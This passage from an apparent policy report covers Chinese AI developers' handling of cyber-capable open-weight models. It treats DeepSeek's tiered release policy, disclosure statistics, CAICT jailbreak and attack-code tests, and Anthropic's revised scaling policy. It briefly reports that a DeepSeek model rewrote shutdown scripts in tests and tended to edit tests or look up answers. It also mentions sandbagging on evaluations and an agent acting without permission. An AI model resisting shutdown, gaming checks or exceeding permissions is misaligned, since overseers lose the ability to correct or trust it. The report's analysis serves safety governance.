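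Zhipu's public register of the flaws it has found supports the critics' point about speed. At the time of the announcement, the company had disclosed 53 flaws, about 2 per cent, and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. Embargoes are normal and responsible practice, because they give the people who maintain a program time to repair it before anyone publishes the details. Some of the embargoed flaws may already have been repaired. But two weeks later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, the model that had found them, to the public. Unless the maintainers worked extraordinarily fast, attackers could use it to find many of the same flaws before they were repaired.

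The age of the flaws also matters to both attackers and defenders. Code from the 1980s and 1990s often has no active maintainer, so there may be nobody to fix them. Even when a fix exists, hospitals and factories can take months to install it. In such cases, an easy way of finding flaws helps attackers more than defenders, at least until the owner replaces the system.

Much therefore depends on how long defenders can use a model before attackers get it. Each Chinese company has decided this for itself. Zhipu gave its partners two weeks. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as an online service up to 11 days before the date it had set for releasing the weights, but the service was open to everyone, not just defenders. Chinese developers have no known joint programme that gives the maintainers of important software early access to new models. Such a programme would be more useful than separate lists of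 partners, because different models tend to find the same flaws, and a maintainer who had dealt with one company's findings would be better prepared for the next company's release.

Defenders get more warning when a new ability appears in closed models first. AISI points out that they can use the gap of four to seven months between closed and open models to estimate when the ability will be available without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. Defenders can start preparing now with the closed models, if they can get access to them.

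### Tencent's Hy4 and the proposed export controls

Tencent took similar steps with Hy4, an open model it launched in early November. It trained the model on a limited amount of cybersecurity data and says it removed the model's ability to hack while keeping its ability to defend, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by Reuters and the *South China Morning Post*. The *Post* saw a wider trend of leading Chinese companies limiting the hacking skills of their best open models after several incidents.

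Tencent's claim is stronger than Moonshot's and harder to believe in full, because a model that can find a flaw in order to repair it can also tell an attacker where the flaw is. Tencent may well have made Hy4 worse at building exploits while leaving it good at reviewing and repairing code, which would be worthwhile. To show this, the company would need to publish scores for both skills, with and without the missing data, as Moonshot did for exploits alone. Moonshot's figures do not show whether its model also became worse at defence.

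In mid-October, the government proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious software, and restricting the export of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger that they could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. It was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week later.

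The draft is unlikely to have caused Moonshot's decision, because removing data from two stages of training and comparing the results takes longer than a week. The company may have known about the draft in advance, though. MiniMax announced its restrictions well after the draft, and its decision to share M4's sensitive abilities only within China would fit the proposed controls.

It is less clear what the controls would mean for open weights. People abroad can download published weights immediately, which looks very much like an export. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, but it is also excellent at finding vulnerabilities, so a strict official could count it as a restricted tool. Policy analysts had already warned in July that regulation might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

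An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV suggested a milder reading of the rules in October, writing that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). On that reading, the rules would mainly affect specialised hacking products, and a developer could keep publishing a general model that can do much of the same work. Companies would still have a reason to be careful, because a media account can't bind the officials who will apply the final text, and a model with weaker hacking skills is less likely to attract those officials' attention.

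Export controls would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a criminal in China could use an unrestricted model against a Chinese hospital without exporting anything. For general-purpose models, the developer still decides what to remove and how long to wait before publishing the weights. DeepSeek has gone further than its competitors, which decide case by case, by writing down in advance which models need stricter safety checks before release.

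## DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk

In December 2026, DeepSeek explained for the first time under what conditions it would withhold a model's weights. Until then it had routinely published its models' weights, and outsiders knew little about whether it tested the models for dangerous abilities before release.

### The record before December 2026

Unnamed sources quoted by the *South China Morning Post* said DeepSeek tested for severe risks in 2025, but the company kept any results private. Chang and Hsiao relayed the report that September in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, noting that the scope and timing of the tests remained unknown. They linked the secrecy to Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. Unpublished tests can help a company decide what to release, but other developers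 can't learn from them and the public can't judge how careful they were.

The same month, *Nature* published DeepSeek's research paper on R1, which included a safety section. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate without the company's filters, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with them. It also warned that people could jailbreak the model and that further training of the public weights could weaken its protections. The tests mainly measured whether the model gave harmful answers, such as help with crime or discriminatory remarks, and not how far it could help someone build a weapon.

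In another document from 2025, DeepSeek explained in general terms how it trains its models. According to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, the company warned of abuse and of "hallucination", meaning confident false answers. DeepSeek also wrote in the document that it wanted to protect users' "right to know and control". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's references to web pages, e-books and licensed data, but scores it zero for disclosing how it acquired the data.

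Criticism grew sharper when DeepSeek released V3.2 in early December 2025. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the model's documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them, and thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he argued that a developer has to notice when an open model becomes dangerous before publishing it. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce sexual images of children. Copies still circulate, although the original is no longer available.

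Hashim also feared that if DeepSeek appeared careless, American companies would have an excuse to cut corners, and supporters of restrictions on chip exports to China would have a better argument.

### The policy appears, then disappears

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026, but the file was gone by the next day. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported this in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), with screenshots of the page on both dates. Guancha relied on copies that other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal.

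DeepSeek may have wanted to correct a mistake, or someone inside or outside the company may have objected. The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, which ChinaTechNews was still presenting as current on 6 December. But a company can easily withdraw a promise that exists only on its own website.

The policy covers what DeepSeek calls systemic risks, a term it uses interchangeably with "frontier risks". (The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework uses "systemic" more narrowly.) DeepSeek's premise is that the most advanced general-purpose models may already be able to cause such harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). It names four risk areas:

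- cyberattacks, above all large-scale ones
- chemical and biological risks, where a model makes it easier to design, obtain, release or use a weapon
- harmful manipulation, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people or a few very powerful ones
- loss of control

DeepSeek defines loss of control in the usual way but specifies which behaviours it covers. These include self-replication, deception, seeking power, resisting changes to set goals, and creating or improving AI systems without human direction (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

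DeepSeek tests for loss of control before an open release, a risk that the companion framework for open weights by Tse and colleagues leaves out. However, DeepSeek's weapons category does not include nuclear and radiological weapons, which ByteDance's new safety department is supposed to cover.

### Three questions and two channels

In each risk area, DeepSeek's evaluators assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The company also considers the resources a model can use and where people will run it.

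The answers can differ between DeepSeek's online service and its downloadable weights because the service's filters do not come with the download. DeepSeek therefore assesses the two separately, and approval for the online service does not cover the weights. Before an open release, evaluators test the model in all four areas with the service's guardrails switched off.

A week earlier, Concordia AI had published a test of V4 Pro that showed how much the guardrails matter. A company that tested only its online service would learn little about the version people download.

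A model with its guardrails switched off still refuses some requests because of its training, but users can retrain it to comply. Tse and colleagues recommend testing retrained copies, but the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention any requirement to do so. If the evaluators only switch off the guardrails, they will underestimate what a determined user can get out of the model. Their second question, about what a model is inclined to do, is also much less useful for assessing misuse, because a user can change those inclinations.

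*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed press account of the policy, describes three groups of safeguards. The first applies to the model itself. DeepSeek checks the sources of its training data, filters the text and later trains the model on carefully labelled examples. The second group is the guardrails around the online service. The third applies to open weights and includes documentation, licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm, and a promise to monitor outside research and reports of problems after release.

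Of these, only the work on the model itself limits what a downloaded copy can do. Licence terms may deter companies with lawyers, but not criminals. It is also unclear how such terms would fit with the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for most of its open models and which does not ban harmful use.

DeepSeek also promises to protect unpublished weights against theft and unauthorised release. This protection will matter more if DeepSeek starts withholding models from release, since a thief could publish or sell the weights.

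### Tiers L1, L2 and L3

The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models. DeepSeek uses two reference groups: the strongest models that anyone can download, and the world's leading models that people can reach only through a service their developer controls. Let *c* be the candidate's level in one risk area, *o* the level of the strongest open model, and *f* the level of the leading controlled models. The tiers are then:

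L1: c < o

L2: o ≤ c < f

L3: c ≥ f

The formulas make the rule look more exact than it is, because DeepSeek has not set numerical limits and leaves the comparison to expert judgement. Each tier has its own conditions for publishing weights:

| Tier | Position in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | A routine safety evaluation |
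| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Approval by the ethics committee and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the risk remaining after safeguards comes to an outcome that DeepSeek considers intolerable, using categories from the Shanghai framework. For L2, DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that keep working after release. For L3, it keeps the weights private by default. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the condition for release as documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, so the people who want to publish the weights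 must provide that evidence.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek says it will not release the model. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot tried the last option with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data, but much of the ability survived.

Press accounts disagree on whether the policy compares capabilities or risk, which could change a model's tier. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes a comparison of capabilities, while 程 describes a comparison of risk. Guancha supports the capability reading, since it writes of performance on benchmarks. If the policy compares risk, a very capable model that behaved well in tests could end up in a lower tier. That would be a mistake for open-weight models, because good behaviour is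 easier to remove than capability.

### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is behind in biology but better at hacking than any open model. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100:

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading controlled model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 75 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 85 | L1 |
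| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 65 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |

The new model's average is 61.25, and the average of the highest open scores is 67.5. Under an overall ranking, the model would be in L1 and would pass after a routine evaluation. But DeepSeek rates each area separately, so the model is L2 for cyberattacks.

That one rating governs the whole release, because a developer can't publish a model's knowledge of biology without also publishing its hacking skills. DeepSeek would have to analyse how close the model comes to the red line for cyberattacks, test it without guardrails, and consider giving it to security teams first. The ethics committee would then vote on whether to release the weights. Meanwhile, the company could offer the model online if online access passed a separate assessment. If the cyber score were 92 instead of 80, the model would be in L3,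 and the weights would stay private unless the analysis documented a sufficient margin.

The rule can miss risks in a model like V4 Pro 0813. Its dangerous capabilities trailed those of the best open models, so it would probably be in L1 throughout, and its weights would not need the committee's approval. Yet the model rewrote shutdown scripts in Concordia's tests, and Concordia stressed that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use. The routine evaluation for L1 includes questions about tendencies and safeguards, so it could still catch such problems, but the model would get the least scrutiny.

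### Reward hacking and misleading scores

The tiers also depend on whether test scores reflect what a model can do. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, can make the scores misleading. DeepSeek encountered this problem when it trained R1. It explained in *Nature* that a second AI model acting as judge can be exploited in this way, so for mathematics and programming it used fixed rules instead, such as checking the final answer or running the code against tests.

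Fixed rules are harder to fool with a persuasive answer, but they offer less protection with agents. An agent that can edit files may change the test meant to check its code, or look up the expected result. Concordia saw some of this tendency in V4 Pro. Neither R1's reward rules nor the published accounts of the new policy show how DeepSeek trains agents not to do this.

Placing a model in too low a tier is more dangerous than placing it in too high a tier. A model that finds the answers to a hacking test may be placed too high, which takes DeepSeek extra time but doesn't endanger anyone. A model that deliberately does badly may be placed in L1, and DeepSeek could then publish its weights with too little scrutiny. Cheating on a safety test is also dangerous, because it makes the model look better behaved than it is. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of what a model did during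 a test, as Concordia's did, and not just the final score.

### The committee, the testers and the model card

The ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the weights of every L2 or L3 model. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. It may also meet the legal duty, dating from April 2026, to have such a committee.

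DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate a model separate from those that manage its release, which makes it harder for a product manager with a launch date to soften a test result. But the product manager's team and the team that built the model both sit on the committee that decides how to act on the results. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the committee's safety members can veto a release or whether a simple majority is enough.

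DeepSeek's arrangement is still clearer than ByteDance's. No public description of ByteDance's new safety department mentions a power to delay a model. At DeepSeek, a named body must approve the release of an L2 or L3 model's weights, which makes it harder for the company to publish them without anyone taking responsibility.

The public will see the results mainly through the model card, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. According to 程, the card will describe the model's size, intended uses, known limitations and training data. It will also confirm that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. This answers Hashim's complaint about V3.2. Readers could tell whether DeepSeek had tested the model, but the summary may not be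 enough to judge how well.

### Why DeepSeek wants to keep publishing weights

The policy begins by defending open weights. DeepSeek writes that it does not regard openness itself as a risk and that it wants to manage the dangers while preserving the benefits. It argues that open models speed up research and innovation and let outsiders examine how a model behaves. Organisations can run them on their own machines and keep their data there. They can also adapt the models for their own defence, which makes them less dependent on a single provider.

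Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, stress-tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found its built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. Such findings come too late to fix copies that people have already downloaded.

None of these benefits requires DeepSeek to publish its newest model as soon as training ends. A hospital can use last year's model, and researchers can study it. The policy implicitly reflects this, because its strictest conditions apply only to frontier models. As a result, users abroad may have only online access to DeepSeek's best models, while the weights they can download are somewhat older or less capable.

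### Thresholds that move with rivals

Comparing a new model with existing open models is sensible because what matters is the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. If criminals can already download a model that is good at hacking, a slightly weaker one gives them little they didn't have. Withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful product and hardly hinder criminals.

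But the threshold for L1 rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger open model. In the worked example, DeepSeek's model scored 80 for cyberattacks and the strongest open model scored 75. If a rival published a model that scored 85 while DeepSeek's committee was still deliberating, DeepSeek's model would drop from L2 to L1. It would no longer need the red-line analysis or the committee's vote, although it could do as much damage as before.

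Now that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, DeepSeek's rule would assign L1 to a model with slightly weaker hacking skills. Six months earlier, the same model would have been far better at hacking than any model available for download.

Competition can also raise the threshold step by step, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge in their framework. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model after careful review and a rival then publishes a slightly more capable one, DeepSeek's next model can match the rival's with another L2 review or stay just below it without one. The frontier threshold also rises as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improve their controlled models, so a level of ability that counts as L3 today may be L2 next year.

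DeepSeek's policy includes two partial remedies. First, its evaluators record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. A committee that gave weight to the cumulative contribution could refuse a model even if it added little to what was already available. Second, the policy's red lines describe outcomes that are intolerable whatever competitors do. Moonshot's standard for hacking has no such limit.

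The remedies work best in L2 and L3, where a red-line analysis is compulsory, but they leave a gap in L1. If another developer published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could class its own, slightly weaker model as L1 even if it also crossed the line. A routine evaluation might reveal the danger, but the policy would not require a red-line analysis, its most careful procedure. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring this analysis for every model once the strongest open model in the relevant area has reached a worrying level.

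The marginal argument also leaves out the cost of running a model. A DeepSeek model that was slightly less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro but ran on a tenth of the hardware would give many more people nearly the same ability, and a comparison of test scores would still put it in L1.

### Expert judgement and outside enforcement

Companies have reasons to avoid fixed score thresholds. Developers replace benchmarks every few months as models reach the top scores, and nobody knows which score on a biology test corresponds to real help with a weapon. A company that promised to stop at 80 points might find that the test had become meaningless, or that a model scoring 75 was dangerous for a reason the test did not measure. Experts can take these problems into account when they assess a model.

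Committee members can also talk themselves into a release, because DeepSeek has not defined a "sufficient" safety margin and they will have to interpret the term when an expensive model is already finished. A number set in advance would make it more obvious when the company had changed its mind. Without one, two honest groups of experts could reach opposite decisions from the same results, and outsiders could not say that either had broken the policy.

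Publishing the reasoning would help, but DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a nerve agent would be dangerous. DeepSeek could remove those details and still disclose which tests it ran, how large it judged the margin to be and whether any committee member objected. For the riskiest releases the policy allows, the model card might contain only a conclusion and a few sentences of explanation. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still have to test downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

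The tiers govern publication more than development. No published account mentions a level at which DeepSeek would have to stop training a model or using it internally. DeepSeek counts loss of control among its four main risks, but a rule about releasing weights applies too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

No outside body enforces the policy. Chinese rules for AI services exempt the publication of open models, and there is no stated penalty if DeepSeek breaks its own promise. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 asks more practical questions, such as how DeepSeek will measure a safety margin and whether it will keep running the tests without guardrails.

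Regular outside tests would be the most useful addition. DeepSeek has already commissioned one from Concordia, but the report appeared in late November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name. Tencent, by contrast, had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test Hy4 before its release, according to Stan. A test before release can still change the decision about the weights, and it would give DeepSeek's committee an opinion from outside the company. Even without such a test, when DeepSeek releases its next general-purpose model, outsiders will be able to check whether the model card contains the promised safety statement.

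## How often Chinese developers publish safety results

Chinese developers have rarely published safety results, so DeepSeek's promise to publish a safety summary with every general-purpose model departs from usual practice. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Only nine models, or 1.1 per cent, had a result published at or before launch.

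The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. The count ends just before autumn, so it excludes Moonshot's figures on the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the count measures

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was public and could be matched to a specific model, so a general statement about a company's commitment to safety would not qualify. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. For another 13, it found some disclosure but no result that it could match to the model. Including those 13 would raise the share only to 5.1 per cent.

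For 22 of the 31 models, the safety result came out after launch. A late result is of little use for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are released.

The share is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted every release, including small variants. Suppose a developer releases a model in five sizes, each with a general and a coding version, and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest general version. Its share would be one in ten, or 10 per cent, even though it tested its most capable model. A developer that released a single model with an equally thorough report would score 100 per cent.

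The small variants still matter because more people can run them, and a coding version may be better at writing malware than the general model. But a separate figure for flagship models would better show how companies treat their most dangerous products. A figure for each year would also help, because the count goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere tested language models for catastrophic risks. If most of the 31 results are recent, Chinese companies now publish at a higher rate than 3.6 per cent.

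The total also combines four large companies with five younger ones and gives the most weight to developers with many small models, so it can't show whether start-ups are more open than large firms. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison and don't suggest that size matters much. In July 2026, Zhipu and Alibaba scored almost the same, and DeepSeek scored well below both.

### A comparison of flagship models

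No known study has counted Western models in the same way, so it is unknown how far 3.6 per cent is below the American or European figure. Google, Meta and Mistral have also published many small models, and counting them all would lower the Western share too.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compared nine flagship models by whether their developers had published tests in five areas: biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3. Anthropic and Google had published tests in all five areas, OpenAI and Meta in all but manipulation, and xAI in all but automated AI research.

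Zhipu's GLM-5 is a borderline case. Zhipu reported that the model scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment because Zhipu had presented the score as a measure of ability. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7, comparing the model with earlier ones and drawing a conclusion about the danger. Because developers can use the same kind of score to promote a model or to assess its risk, researchers who count safety disclosures have to judge how each score was used, and a looser rule would produce a higher total.

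A large gap remains when only flagship models are compared, which avoids the problem of small variants. Five of the six Western developers had published dangerous-capability tests of these models, while none of the three Chinese developers had published any that the institute accepted.

### The AI Safety Index

The index grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July edition, the institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Zhipu answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi from Beijing, then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They judged companies against a fixed standard rather than one another, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

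| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) |

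The three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment because they had published almost nothing for the reviewers to assess. None had a public programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in a model's behaviour. Zhipu confirmed in the survey that it had commissioned no outside safety tests of GLM-5 before release. The outside review of GLM-5.3 that August came too late to be included in the index.

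Their best grades were for current harms, which relies heavily on safety benchmarks run by outside researchers. One reviewer found Alibaba's results "stronger than expected" and praised the company for disclosing how its models tend to misbehave. Reviewers also said Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. DeepSeek's models did much worse on the benchmarks.

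Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks. The finding on Zhipu contradicts the institute's own record from November 2025, which listed the company's framework as published. It supports AI Frontiers' finding that Zhipu had not kept its Seoul promise. Zhipu and Alibaba got slightly better grades than DeepSeek in this domain because they have dedicated safety teams. Reviewers also noted that Zhipu was more transparent than its Chinese peers and had some useful procedures for responding to incidents.

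The harshest criticism concerned existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The index calls leaving this entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". It recommends, in the same words for each company, that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish a framework, do more than follow regulation, and set up a policy to protect whistleblowers. The identical wording suggests that the reviewers had too little information to give each company specific advice.

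The reviewers' criticism of the Chinese companies is largely fair, although the index arguably favors the American practice of writing and publishing voluntary policies. To account for this, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and suggested that companies there may make fewer voluntary promises because the government expects other things of them. But according to the same summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or defines how to assess them. A company that only follows the rules therefore has no obligation to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

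All three companies scored higher in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, when Zhipu had 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. Some of the decline may come from changes in the method, since the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half, which is harder to explain this way. The current gap of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

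The institute acknowledges that bad practice and bad disclosure are also hard to tell apart in the index. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing can get the same grade for risk assessment as one that doesn't test at all. Outside tests can partly make up for this because they measure the models themselves.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT has tested Chinese models since April 2024, and its work with the industry alliance helps it persuade companies to take part. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that only CAICT updated its benchmark regularly.

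The published results have varied in scope. The first round included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. All 15 models in that test gave false answers more than 10 per cent of the time, and CAICT puts the rate for models that also handle images or sound at over 30 per cent. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but he corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

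Those tests covered 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter summary of the full results, which were published in November 2025. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

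A model that can write working attack code may still fail to carry out an attack. In a separate study from around the same time, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners tested seven frontier models in realistic networks with several computers and real defences. The models exploited some simple flaws but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. That conclusion is now out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into defended test networks by itself in late 2026. CAICT's finding about weak safeguards has become more important as models have become more capable.

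CAICT named the three companies but left most of the individual results anonymous. Eleven of the 15 models were medium or high risk, and only six came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't show which company made the two high-risk models, so a business choosing a coding assistant couldn't tell from them which product to avoid.

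CAICT sometimes names the model it tests. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. But it also reported, without naming the model, that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200 per cent under attack. That means the rate tripled, which could be from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July. The programme had five categories and included tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and agents. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Certificates give companies a reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. The tests of open-source coding models did not need the developers' cooperation, because anyone can download such models.

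Chinese authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT has observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A good result on a Chinese benchmark may therefore provide little information about catastrophic risk.

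### Untested, unpublished or known only to regulators

The developers of the 813 models without a disclosure may have run safety tests and kept the results to themselves or given them only to the government. If nobody tested a model, even its developer doesn't know how dangerous it is. A developer that tested its model privately can act on the results, but outsiders can't check them. If regulators have the results, they can intervene, but users and foreign governments still can't see them.

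Outsiders can seldom prove that a company did not test. Zhipu's survey answer is a rare confirmation that one kind of test didn't take place, but it doesn't cover the company's internal work. CAICT's results for coding models suggest that the developers either hadn't checked how easily a beginner could get attack code or had checked and released the models anyway.

DeepSeek reportedly tested for severe risks in 2025 without publishing the results. The industry alliance's transparency pledge doesn't require companies to publish such results.

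Developers of public chatbots in China normally report safety results to regulators, and those who break the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, or have their service suspended. Many of the 813 models have therefore probably undergone some safety testing. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

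The Chinese filings mainly concern content, so regulators may still know little about a model's dangerous abilities. A draft standard in Shanghai goes a little further by listing biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but the evaluation it requires covers only help with cyberattacks, such as malicious code and phishing emails. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", and does not require regular attacks on models to find their weaknesses.

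The government may have no test results for a model that its developer publishes only as downloadable files, because open releases are exempt from most of the rules.

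## What the cases share, and how they compare with Western frameworks

In early 2025 CAICT referred Chinese companies that had signed the industry pledge to two American examples, the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have since rewritten their frameworks, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause development unilaterally. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

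Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set levels of ability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said this version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

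Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, argues that if one developer stops to build better protections while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but wants to be prepared. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone.

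A company could use this reasoning to defend almost any release, since some rival will usually be less careful. Anthropic limits its own use of it with two conditional promises. It will delay a model as needed if it has a clear lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay a model if all competitors with comparable models have strong protections and its own are weaker.

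Neither condition is easy to meet. Meeting the first would require Anthropic to know what its rivals are training in private. The second fails if a single frontier developer is careless, and that developer could be Chinese. Once DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models were strong enough to count as frontier models, a credible safety framework at either company would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for going ahead.

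Both promises apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

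Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It has since taken a similar step. 刘 reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to have more time for safeguards. The decision shows that a company can delay training without having promised to, but nobody could have required Anthropic to do so.

The policy has three other thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make new ones. The third covers models that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that a misaligned one could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later.

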